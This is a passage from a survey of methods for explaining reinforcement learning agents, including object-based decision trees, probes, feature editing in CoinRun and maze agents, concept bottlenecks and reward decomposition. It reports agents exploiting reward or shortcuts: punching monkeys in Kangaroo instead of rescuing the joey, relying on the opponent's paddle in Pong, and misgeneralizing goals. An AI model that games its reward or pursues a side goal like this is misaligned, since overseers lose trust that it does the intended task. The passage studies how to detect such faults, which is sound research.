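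## Does describing the scene as objects and relations reveal more?

The distance between two objects in a game is hard to find on a heatmap, but a designer can give it to the agent as a number. Object-centric agents build on this idea, and their policies receive a list of objects with properties such as position and colour instead of raw pixels. An overseer can then look for explanations like "the ball is above the paddle, so the paddle moves up".

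### Painting over one object at a time

Objects can also help to explain an agent that still receives a picture. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object by comparing the screen with stored images. They paint over the object with the background colour and measure how much this changes the Q-value of the chosen action. For an object *o* in state *s*, the score is

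$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the same screen without the object. Suppose that going right in Ms. Pac-Man has a Q-value of 12. If painting over some dots lowers it to 10, the dots score 2, which means the agent expects to gain from them. If painting over a ghost raises it to 15, the ghost scores −3. Greydanus and colleagues' heatmaps square the change, so a ghost and a dot could look equally bright.

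Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict the agent's next move in ten short clips. Half saw screenshots of the last few moments, and half saw maps that shaded each object by its score. The two groups did about equally well overall, at 56.5% correct with screenshots and 58.0% with maps. The maps worked better in one clip, where Pac-Man could turn left for a cherry or keep going down towards some dots. Three quarters of the people with screenshots predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. Among those with maps, 60% predicted down, which is where the agent went. The map seems to have kept some people from assuming that the agent valued what they would. In another clip, the screenshots worked better.

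These maps give each object a separate score, so they cannot express a relation between two objects.

### From the screen to a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put relations into the agent itself. Their agents are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck forces a model to make its decision from quantities that people can understand. Delfosse and colleagues build a SCoBot in four steps:

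1. **Extract the objects.** Each one comes with its type, its current and previous position, and other properties such as size, colour and orientation.
2. **Compute relations.** A fixed set of functions turns the objects into numbers, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. **Train a small network.** It learns by trial and error to choose actions from these numbers.
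4. **Distil the network into a decision tree.** An algorithm called VIPER trains the tree to copy the network's choices.

The finished agent is the tree, so a person can explain a decision by starting at the top and following the answers down to an action. In Skiing, the player has to steer between pairs of flags. At one moment the agent chose to go right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. If the skier is at position 60 and the flag is at 80, the distance is 20 and the agent turns right. If the flag were at 70, the distance would be 10 and the agent would follow the other branch.

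Despite being readable, SCoBots scored about as well across nine Atari games as agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on pixels for the same number of frames.

### Pong from 2018 to 2024

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. The agent plays against an opponent built into the game.

Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it, they thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. They changed their minds after looking at heatmaps. As the ball approached, almost nothing was bright except the agent's paddle, and the ball lit up only after the winning shot. They concluded that the agent was executing a precise series of actions to exploit a deterministic game, in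 which the same moves always have the same results, and took this as evidence that it had overfitted to this particular opponent. The survey by Atrey and colleagues lists this among the claims that nobody followed up with an experiment.

Six years later, Delfosse and colleagues produced heatmaps for other Pong agents, and these highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked sensible, since a good player would watch all three. The two sets of heatmaps don't necessarily conflict, because the agents were different. The 2018 agent had a memory, for instance, and Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents in a version of the game that randomly repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which would make a memorised series of moves much less reliable.

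The SCoBots tree explained the agent's moves more specifically. The agent based them on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This puzzled the researchers until they saw that the game makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

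Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing as usual. Scores fell to about the level of random play for both the SCoBots and the pixel agents, whose heatmaps had looked reasonable. The researchers also tried an opponent that stops moving once it has returned the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) repeated this second test on six kinds of pixel agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. On Pong's scale of −21 to 21, an agent trained with the PPO algorithm fell from 18 to −15, and four others also lost heavily. The exception was IMPALA, which has a more complex network and fell only from 9 to 6.

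To stop the agent from relying on the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. They report that an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also stopped agents from relying on the opponent. However, removing the opponent from the list takes away information that a strong player might use to aim away from it.

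### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

Delfosse and colleagues found a different fault in Kangaroo. According to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch them. Delfosse and colleagues say punching earns more reward than the rescue.

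Punching probably does earn more points than heading for the joey, once an agent has had time to get good at it. In their own experiments, agents given an extra reward for progress towards the joey completed the level and averaged 4,050 points, while agents without it averaged 2,777. But these agents trained for only 20 million frames. Blüml and colleagues trained a PPO agent on pixels for 200 million frames, and it scored 13,525. When they removed the monkeys and coconuts, which left a safe route to the joey, the same agent scored 0. People did better after this change, averaging 2,431 points instead of 460.

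A list of objects can show that the agent punches when a monkey is close. To recognise this as a fault, an overseer also has to know what the game is about, which the documentation explained, and how the game awards points. If an agent punched monkeys only to clear its way to the joey, its decision tree might contain the same test for a nearby monkey.

Delfosse and colleagues had a similar problem with Skiing. They first rewarded the agent based on its distance to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. Distances to the flags could appear in the tree of a skier that races through the gate or one that stops there, so these relations don't show which outcome the agent is pursuing.

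### A tree with no goal in it

The DistShift grid world comes closer to revealing a wrong objective. In this case, from *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the goal was always in the top right corner. The case first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), which introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly instead of copying a network.

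The agent sees a block of three squares by three, and each test in its tree checks whether a certain object is in a certain square. The researchers found that the agent had learned only to keep an empty square on its left, which amounted to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. These two habits were enough to reach the goal in training, but the agent failed when the layout changed, as did neural networks trained on the same layout.

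A tree like this is the whole policy, so if it contains no test for the goal, the agent cannot be looking for the goal. A dim patch on a heatmap is weaker evidence that the agent ignores something, because hiding the pixels in another way might make the patch bright. If a complete tree for a CoinRun agent had contained no test for the coin, it could have shown that the agent was not looking for the coin. A test for the coin would be as ambiguous as a bright spot over the coin on a heatmap.

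The researchers retrained SYMPOL with the goal and the lava in random places. The new tree included tests for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the rearranged grids.

### Easier games that agents fail

Blüml and colleagues investigated how common shortcuts like the one in Pong are by making Atari games easier. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs, so it can stop the cars in a traffic game or recolour a player. They argue that an agent that has learned to play for the right reasons should do at least as well in an easier version. To check that the changed versions were easier, they had 128 people each practise one game, play it for 15 minutes, and then play a changed version for another 15.

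The table gives average scores for a PPO agent and for people in four of the games.

| Game | Change | PPO agent, before → after | People, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway | All the cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | The ice floes are aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders | The shields are three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 238 → 287 |

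People improved in 13 of the 15 games in the study. Agents usually got worse, and even IMPALA's performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15.

Object-centric agents coped better with changes of colour. In Boxing, an agent given simple masks marking the objects' positions scored 96 both before and after the recolouring. SCoBots kept their losses below 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-centric agents did badly in most games where the change affected how things moved or behaved. Replacing pixels with objects removes misleading colour cues but leaves others, such as the opponent's paddle.

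The comparison somewhat favours people, because they always played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' networks were fixed. The change to Bank Heist, which replaced two of the banks with police cars, was also not clearly a simplification, and people did slightly worse after it. These points don't explain why a boxer becomes helpless when its colour changes, but they make the overall gap harder to interpret.

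### A misleading cue or a wrong objective?

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong agent as having a misaligned goal. They say such agents optimize a "side-goal" that happened to agree with the intended goal in training. Blüml and colleagues similarly take the failures in easier games as evidence of misaligned policies. But relying on a misleading cue is different from pursuing a wrong objective. A driver who gets home by following a neighbour's car will get lost if the neighbour goes elsewhere, but still wants to get home.

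The Pong agent looks like that driver. It used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was, and used that information only to return the ball and score. When the opponent disappeared, the agent played badly and did not achieve something else instead. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, kept dodging obstacles and reaching the end of the level after the coin had moved. Goal misgeneralization requires competence in the new situation, which the Pong agent lacked.

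However, "stay level with the opponent's paddle" could reasonably count as the agent's objective if an objective is whatever description best predicts an agent's behaviour. When the opponent stands still, that description might predict the agent's moves better than "return the ball". One useful test would be whether the agent would find another way to stay level with the paddle if the usual one were blocked. Pong is too simple for this test because the agent can only move up or down, whereas the CoinRun agents had to get past many different obstacles.

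On balance, "misleading cue" is the better description of the Pong case, and it also fits how the agent was fixed. Once the agent could no longer use the opponent's position, it learned to play from the ball, with the same reward as before. Removing the monkeys from the Kangaroo agent's list of objects would probably have made it worse at punching them, but the reward for punching would have remained. The fault in that case was in the reward, which Delfosse and colleagues had to change.

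Many of the failures in easier games could be neither of these. An agent that has only crossed a road between moving cars may not know what to do when the cars stand still, though it could still be trying to cross. A low score shows that the policy doesn't carry over to the new version, but an overseer would have to watch the agent play that version to find out whether it is pursuing something else.

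The distinction matters to an overseer because skilful pursuit of the wrong objective is often harder to notice than the useless or erratic behaviour that may follow when an agent loses its cue. That behaviour is still serious if the agent is driving a car. Object-level explanations are good at exposing cues because a cue is something in the scene. They can also expose a wrong objective when the intended goal is an object and the policy never refers to it, as in DistShift.

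### Where the objects and relations come from

SCoBots had an advantage in these experiments that a robot would not have. Their lists of objects came from OCAtari, which reads object positions from the game's memory and is almost never wrong. To imitate a less reliable source, Delfosse and colleagues dropped 5% of objects from the lists and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Object-centric agents with neural networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

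Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tried a harder version, in which the system had to learn to find objects on the screen without labels. They also turned the agent's network into a set of if-then rules instead of a decision tree. In Pong, their best rule-based agent scored 14.4 with the learned objects and 15.0 with the true ones. In Boxing, the best scores were 51.8 and 91.2, respectively. In Skiing, the system mistook many trees for the skier, and the researchers didn't train an agent with it. Such errors would also make explanations misleading, because "the skier is 20 pixels from the flag" could be describing the position of a tree.

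Someone also has to choose the relations. The tree could test the vertical distance between the paddles because Delfosse and colleagues had included vertical distance among their functions. Without it, the tree would have needed many separate tests on the two positions to approximate the same comparison, making it much harder to read. When they removed all the relations, SCoBots did worse in six of the nine games. Agents that kept their neural networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute relations itself. A network could therefore use an important relation that nobody had listed.

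A list of objects describes some scenes poorly. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze. The straight-line distance to a ghost is a poor measure of the danger if there is a wall in between. They suggest adding path-finding methods, but a designer would have to know in advance that paths were important.

### Is it still the same agent?

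A tree that copies a network may explain it poorly. The SYMPOL paper measured the difference in reward between trained networks and the trees distilled from them using Cohen's d, where anything above 0.8 counts as a large difference. Cohen's d was about 2.5 for larger trees and 3.4 for smaller ones. Grandien and colleagues had the same problem with rules. One of their Pong networks scored 17.4 with the true objects, but the rules extracted from it scored only 4.8.

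SYMPOL avoids the mismatch because it has no network to copy. But in a simulation of landing a spacecraft, its trees scored −57 on average, while an ordinary neural network scored 241. The distilled trees scored even lower. A designer who insists on a readable policy may have to accept a less capable agent, at least in tasks that depend on continuous physical movement.

A tree could also match the network's score while using different information. In ordinary Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so a network that followed the ball could in principle be distilled into a tree that followed the paddle. The experiment with the invisible opponent is valuable because the pixel agents failed it too, which shows that the dependence on the opponent was not just a product of the distillation.

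Even so, a finding about one agent may not apply to another. IMPALA lost only three points against the opponent that stopped moving, so the SCoBots tree would probably have explained that agent's play poorly. The tree gives an overseer good reason to suspect that an agent relies on the opponent's paddle, but to check this, the overseer still has to hide the paddle from the agent that will be used.

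## What do concepts found inside the network add?

Concept methods examine the network that makes the decisions, so they don't depend on a decision tree that may copy it inaccurately. They look for properties, such as "the king is in check", that designers don't have to supply as inputs. A network that receives only pixels may still represent the fact that a pit lies ahead.

A network can represent a concept, use it in a decision, or have it as a goal, and finding the concept in the network doesn't show which role it plays. The table applies this distinction to the coin in CoinRun.

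| Relation | What it means for the coin | What would be evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Represent | The network's internal state carries information about where the coin is. | Someone can predict the coin's position from that internal state. |
| Use | This information affects which action the agent takes. | Altering the information inside the network changes the action. |
| Aim | The agent's behaviour is organised to reach the coin. | The agent keeps finding its way to the coin, by whatever route is open, when the coin no longer coincides with anything else it might be after. |

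An agent that only runs to the right could represent the coin without using it. It could also use the coin as a sign that the level is about to end, without trying to reach it.

### Linear probes and AlphaZero's chess

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small separate model that tries to predict a concept from one layer's activations. A person chooses the concept and labels the examples. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes a probability

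$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b)$$

where **z** is the list of activations, σ is the logistic function, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. With activations (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and *b* = 0, the probe gives σ(1), or about 0.73. The network itself doesn't change. Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful one could work out the concept for itself.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. AlphaZero combines this network with a search through possible moves. They probed for the parts of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and for 116 concepts of their own, such as forks and pins. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from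 human games.

The researchers scored probes for numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, probes for Stockfish's overall score passed 0.75 after ten layers. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in later layers. The researchers also ran probes on the raw board, which already contains all the information, to test whether the network had made that information easier to read.

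A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of these positions where the probe rated White too highly, White could take Black's queen. The network apparently contained something close to Stockfish's score that differed in how it valued half-finished exchanges. The researchers acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

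A probe's failure to find a concept is also ambiguous. Probes for threats did best in AlphaZero's early layers and much worse in later ones, so the network had either finished using the information or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different chess network. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

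In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to determine whether an AlphaZero agent uses the concepts it represents. The agent plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to build a chain across the board. One basic concept in Hex is the bridge, where two pieces can connect in either of two ways, so if the opponent blocks one, the player can take the other. The researchers probed the agent for nine such concepts and built 100 test positions for each. In the tests for concepts that help a player connect, the agent would win if it made the moves the concept called for and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all of these concepts to win.

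These tests show that the agent can act as though it uses the bridge, but they don't connect the action to what the probe found. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not check whether failing to recognise a concept leads to failing to use it. They also concede that all these positions could be read as "interrupt the opponent's chain".

### From a direction to a decision

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which estimates whether a concept affects the network's output. A person again chooses the concept, this time by collecting examples. To test "danger ahead", they collect frames that show danger and a set of random frames, then train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector, $\mathbf{v}_C$, points from the "random" activations towards the "danger" ones.

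The next step is to ask whether a small push in that direction would make a jump more likely. If *h* is the network's logit for jumping, the sensitivity for a frame *x* is

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(\mathbf{z}(x))\cdot \mathbf{v}_C$$

and the TCAV score is the fraction of frames for which this is positive. If the sensitivity is positive in 80 of 100 frames, the score is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with random frames in place of the danger frames shows whether 0.8 is more than chance would give. The score counts a tiny effect the same as a large one and, like other gradient methods, considers only minute changes.

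Editing the network is a more direct test. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this with an agent they had trained on the original version of CoinRun. They let a method find the concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

$$A \approx WH$$

Each row of *H* is a recurring pattern of activations, called a feature, and *W* records how strongly each feature appears at each place on the screen. The researchers then looked at the image patches where each feature was strongest and gave the features labels such as "coin" and "buzzsaw obstacle".

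To check the labels, the researchers changed the weights by hand so that the network would no longer respond to a chosen feature. They tested each edited version on 10,000 levels and counted how often each hazard caused the agent to fail.

| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
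| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

This is good evidence that the agent used the features and that the labels were roughly right. However, the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because when the researchers made them invisible to the original agent, it failed due to buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels.

The coin feature is harder to interpret. Once, when a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin, the agent's estimate of its chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. That estimate is a forecast of reward, and a coin detector would improve it equally well for an agent that was only running to the right, so the rise doesn't show that the coin was the agent's goal.

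### The network that tracked the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for goals in an agent already known to misgeneralize. The agent was one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese was placed at random within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

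Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

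The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that works like a coarse map of the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the decision mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry other information.

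The most striking experiment changed one activation out of 32,768. The researchers set a single point in one channel to a high value, and the agent often went towards the corresponding part of the maze, ignoring the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to a target and calculated their geometric mean:

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing one channel gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 of following the route to the target, across all targets. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. On a ten-step route, this means about a 1% and a 3% chance of walking straight to the target, though the agent could still get there after a detour. Putting real cheese at the target worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

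There is a good argument that this shows the agent was aiming at the cheese. The researchers changed a location, not a move, and the agent still had to get around the walls, turning left in one place and right in another. A channel that only triggered "go up" could not produce those turns. The position in these channels seems to work as a destination, at least some of the time.

The alternative is that the edit changed the network's representation of where the cheese was. Someone who hears that a shop has moved will walk to the new address, whatever their reason for going. A result from Mini and colleagues fits this interpretation. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it while the agent was moving. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, but the effect was often equivalent to stopping the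 network from perceiving it. Similarly, altering the Pong agent's representation of its opponent's paddle would probably redirect the agent's own paddle, although the opponent was only a cue.

On balance, the study supports the claim that this agent sometimes aims at the cheese, but much of the support comes from watching it navigate. The edits show which internal information guides it to the cheese, but not what makes it choose the cheese in one maze and the corner in another.

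A more awkward problem for an overseer is that the cheese was the intended goal. Someone who found the 11 channels, edited them and watched the agent change course might reasonably have concluded that training had worked. Mini and colleagues knew about the corner from the agent's behaviour. They constructed a "top-right vector" from a maze altered to extend further upwards, and adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner. An overseer would most want to remove the wrong goal, but subtracting the vector did not make the agent less likely to go there.

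The evidence also comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* applies the same approach to an agent that must collect three keys in a fixed order, and calls replication in other environments and architectures the most critical target for future work.

### Making the agent decide through concepts

Instead of searching a finished network, a designer can build the concepts in with a concept bottleneck, as in SCoBots. The policy then has two parts:

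$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The first part, *g*, predicts a list of concepts from the state, and the second part, *f*, chooses an action using only that list. A person normally chooses the concepts and provides labels, and the training loss adds the error in the concepts to the usual reinforcement learning loss:

$$L = L^{\text{RL}} + \lambda L^{C}$$

Anyone can then easily test whether the agent uses a concept by changing its value in the list and seeing whether the action changes. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a grid world in which the agent has to unlock a door. Correcting a single concept, whether the door was open, was enough to correct the agent's move.

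LICORICE's main contribution is to reduce labelling. It alternates between training *g* and training *f*, and collects labels only for states where several concept predictors disagree. Its agents reached nearly the maximum reward in five environments with between 300 and 5,000 labelled states, while an earlier method used 1 million to 15 million. With GPT-4o as the labeller, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds but less than 25% in the other three environments. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current ones would probably do better.

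An obvious objection is that the list may not include the concept that matters. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate part of the choice. They start with a large bank of candidate concepts, which people or language models supply, and measure how much it would matter if the agent confused two states:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

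Suppose that jumping and walking have Q-values of 9 and 0 at the edge of a pit, and 8 and 8 on flat ground. Between the two states, the value of jumping differs by 1 and the value of walking by 8. *D* is the larger difference, 8, so a concept such as "pit ahead" is valuable because it separates the states. The algorithm picks a limited number of concepts to keep *D* as small as possible between states that those concepts don't separate. With a quarter of the candidate concepts and perfect concept predictions, its agents beat those using the best simpler selection method by 159% in a pole-balancing task and 44% in simulated insulin dosing. They did poorly in Pong, although a variant designed for imperfect predictions did well there.

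This helps find concepts that affect reward in training, which is not quite what an overseer needs. If "the coin is close" and "the end wall is close" are true in exactly the same training states, they separate the same pairs, so the algorithm could select either. Anyone who read the list of concepts could spot the problem in an agent built on "the end wall is close", but an agent built on "the coin is close" would look fine.

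*CDE* (2025) uses segmentation masks, which outline regions of an image, as its concepts, so it doesn't need a new list of concepts for every environment. This makes the method more general, but a mask is closer to a description of objects than to a concept like "danger ahead".

### When the bottleneck leaks

A concept bottleneck can also carry information that isn't in its labels. Suppose that when there is danger, the "danger ahead" unit outputs 0.91 if the end wall is in view and 0.97 if it isn't. Both values count as "yes", but the second part of the policy could use the difference to detect the wall. An overseer who read only the labels would think the agent was responding to danger.

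*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the standard design contains nothing to prevent this. Training rewards each unit for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying more. The proposed remedy is to minimise

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

the information that unit $Z_j$ carries about the input *X* beyond the concept $C_j$. In the example, this would push the outputs for danger with and without the wall towards the same value.

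Other designs reduce the risk in simpler ways. LICORICE freezes the concept predictor while it trains the rest of the policy, so training for reward can't add extra information to the concept values, although some may be there by accident. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would remove the decimals. *Prism* (2026) goes further by sorting an ordinary agent's activations into clusters and training a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. A cluster number has no decimals that could encode a wall, but somebody has to look at the states in the cluster and name it before the number means anything.

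### Concepts that nobody listed

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known way to let a method choose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations **z** as a longer list of features **f**, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from those features:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = W_d\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

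ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features:

$$\lVert \mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty lets only a few features be active at a time, which often makes them easier to interpret. A person or another model names them afterwards. Researchers have mainly used the method on language models, but they could apply it to any network's activations.

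A sparse autoencoder can find features without being given a list of concepts, but the features it finds depend on its training data. Suppose a CoinRun network represents the coin and the end wall as two directions at right angles, both active at strength 1 whenever the end of the level is in view. Using a separate unit-length feature for each direction would give a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single unit-length feature pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and a person who looked at the frames where it was active could easily label it "coin".

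*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used another method to look for chess concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and many worse ones. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a direction in the network along which the preferred sequence scored higher than the worse ones at every step, using as few activations as possible.

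They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether it improved on new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Another test, of whether the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, because the sample is small and the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves.

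The study is convincing evidence against the complaint that concept methods can find only what people already know. But it assumes AlphaZero's final objective, which is to win or draw. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreats the bishop, because the advanced pawn weakens Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. The concept helps explain how the plan leads to a win, but it would be much less informative if nobody knew that AlphaZero was trying to win.

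### Labels that claim too much

Someone still has to put these concepts into words, and the words can easily go beyond the evidence. Schut and colleagues say their concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which could apply to many chess moves.

People may also disagree about whether a feature means anything. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of CoinRun levels, and two of the researchers independently judged how interpretable the features were. The average was 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels and 20% for agents trained on 100. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, the two judgements were 52.5% and 8.75%. The researchers suggest that interpretable features tend to develop for whatever varies in training. If so, an interpretable feature for the coin's position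 relative to the end of the level is unlikely to develop, because that position never varied.

Labels that mention goals need particular care. Mini and colleagues call the cheese-tracking channels goal representations and refer to "goal-motivation circuits". Their experiments clearly support the narrower description that the channels track the cheese and influence where the agent goes. The word "goal" also implies that the agent is trying to reach the cheese, which evidence about the channels alone can't establish.

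The best way to answer these worries is to test what a label implies. The label "buzzsaw obstacle" implied that an agent without the feature would run into buzzsaws but otherwise play normally, and it did. A label such as "wants the cheese" should imply that removing the feature would stop the agent from seeking the cheese but not from locating it. A probe could check whether the network still represented the cheese's position after the edit. If that information had disappeared too, "sees the cheese" would be the safer label.

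## Can splitting the reward into components show what the agent is after?

Someone has to label a concept found inside a network, and can overstate what it represents. Reward components already have names, because a designer defines and names them before training. A chart showing "safe landing +40, fuel −5" also looks much more like a statement of what the agent is after than a heatmap does.

Such charts are made using reward decomposition, a method that had been used to speed up learning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) adapted it to explain decisions. It is still in use, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents it to engineers as one of the main ways to explain an agent.

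### Adding up rewards and Q-values

The reward has to be a sum of named parts, one for each component *c*:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$$

Each component then has its own Q-value, the future reward of that kind that the agent can expect. These also add up to the ordinary Q-value:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a racing agent swerves. Swerving has a Q-value of 12 and going straight has a Q-value of 7, but these totals don't explain the choice. If we split them into components, swerving gets 13 for progress and −1 for collisions, while going straight gets 15 and −8. The agent gives up a little progress to avoid a likely crash.

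Many rewards already have this form. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, whose reward added up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. The second equation is exact, but only if every component's Q-value is for the same policy π. Some learning methods break this condition.

### Which next action should each component assume?

During training, the agent takes an action, receives a reward $r_c$ for each component and arrives in a new state *s′*. It then moves its estimate for each component towards

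$$r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules for choosing the next action *a′* in this formula. Suppose *s′* is a fork where one path leads to gold worth 10 and the other to treasure worth 15, and the agent can't go back. The table shows the fork's value under each rule, ignoring discounting and assuming the agent picks a path at random 10% of the time while learning.

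| Rule | Next action it assumes | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture) | The best one for each component separately | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| drSARSA | The one the agent takes while exploring | 0.5 | 14.25 | 14.75 |
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The one with the highest total | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Only the drQ row describes what the trained agent will collect. HRA counts both prizes, although the agent can have only one. drSARSA includes the occasional random turn towards the gold, which the agent will no longer make once it stops exploring.

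Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each component if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Roughly, the totals behave as they do in ordinary Q-learning, and once the best actions have the highest totals, the agent is learning each component's value for a fixed policy. The researchers also built a version of drQ that uses neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

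Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to make learning easier, not to explain decisions, and it achieved above-human performance in Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledge that its totals don't generally lead to the best policy. They also tried a variant that computes each component's values as if the agent will move at random from then on. Those values add up correctly, and the variant did better than standard HRA in a fruit-collecting task. But a chart of them would show the rewards expected for an agent that moves at random, not for the one making the decision.

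### Gold that the agent never collects

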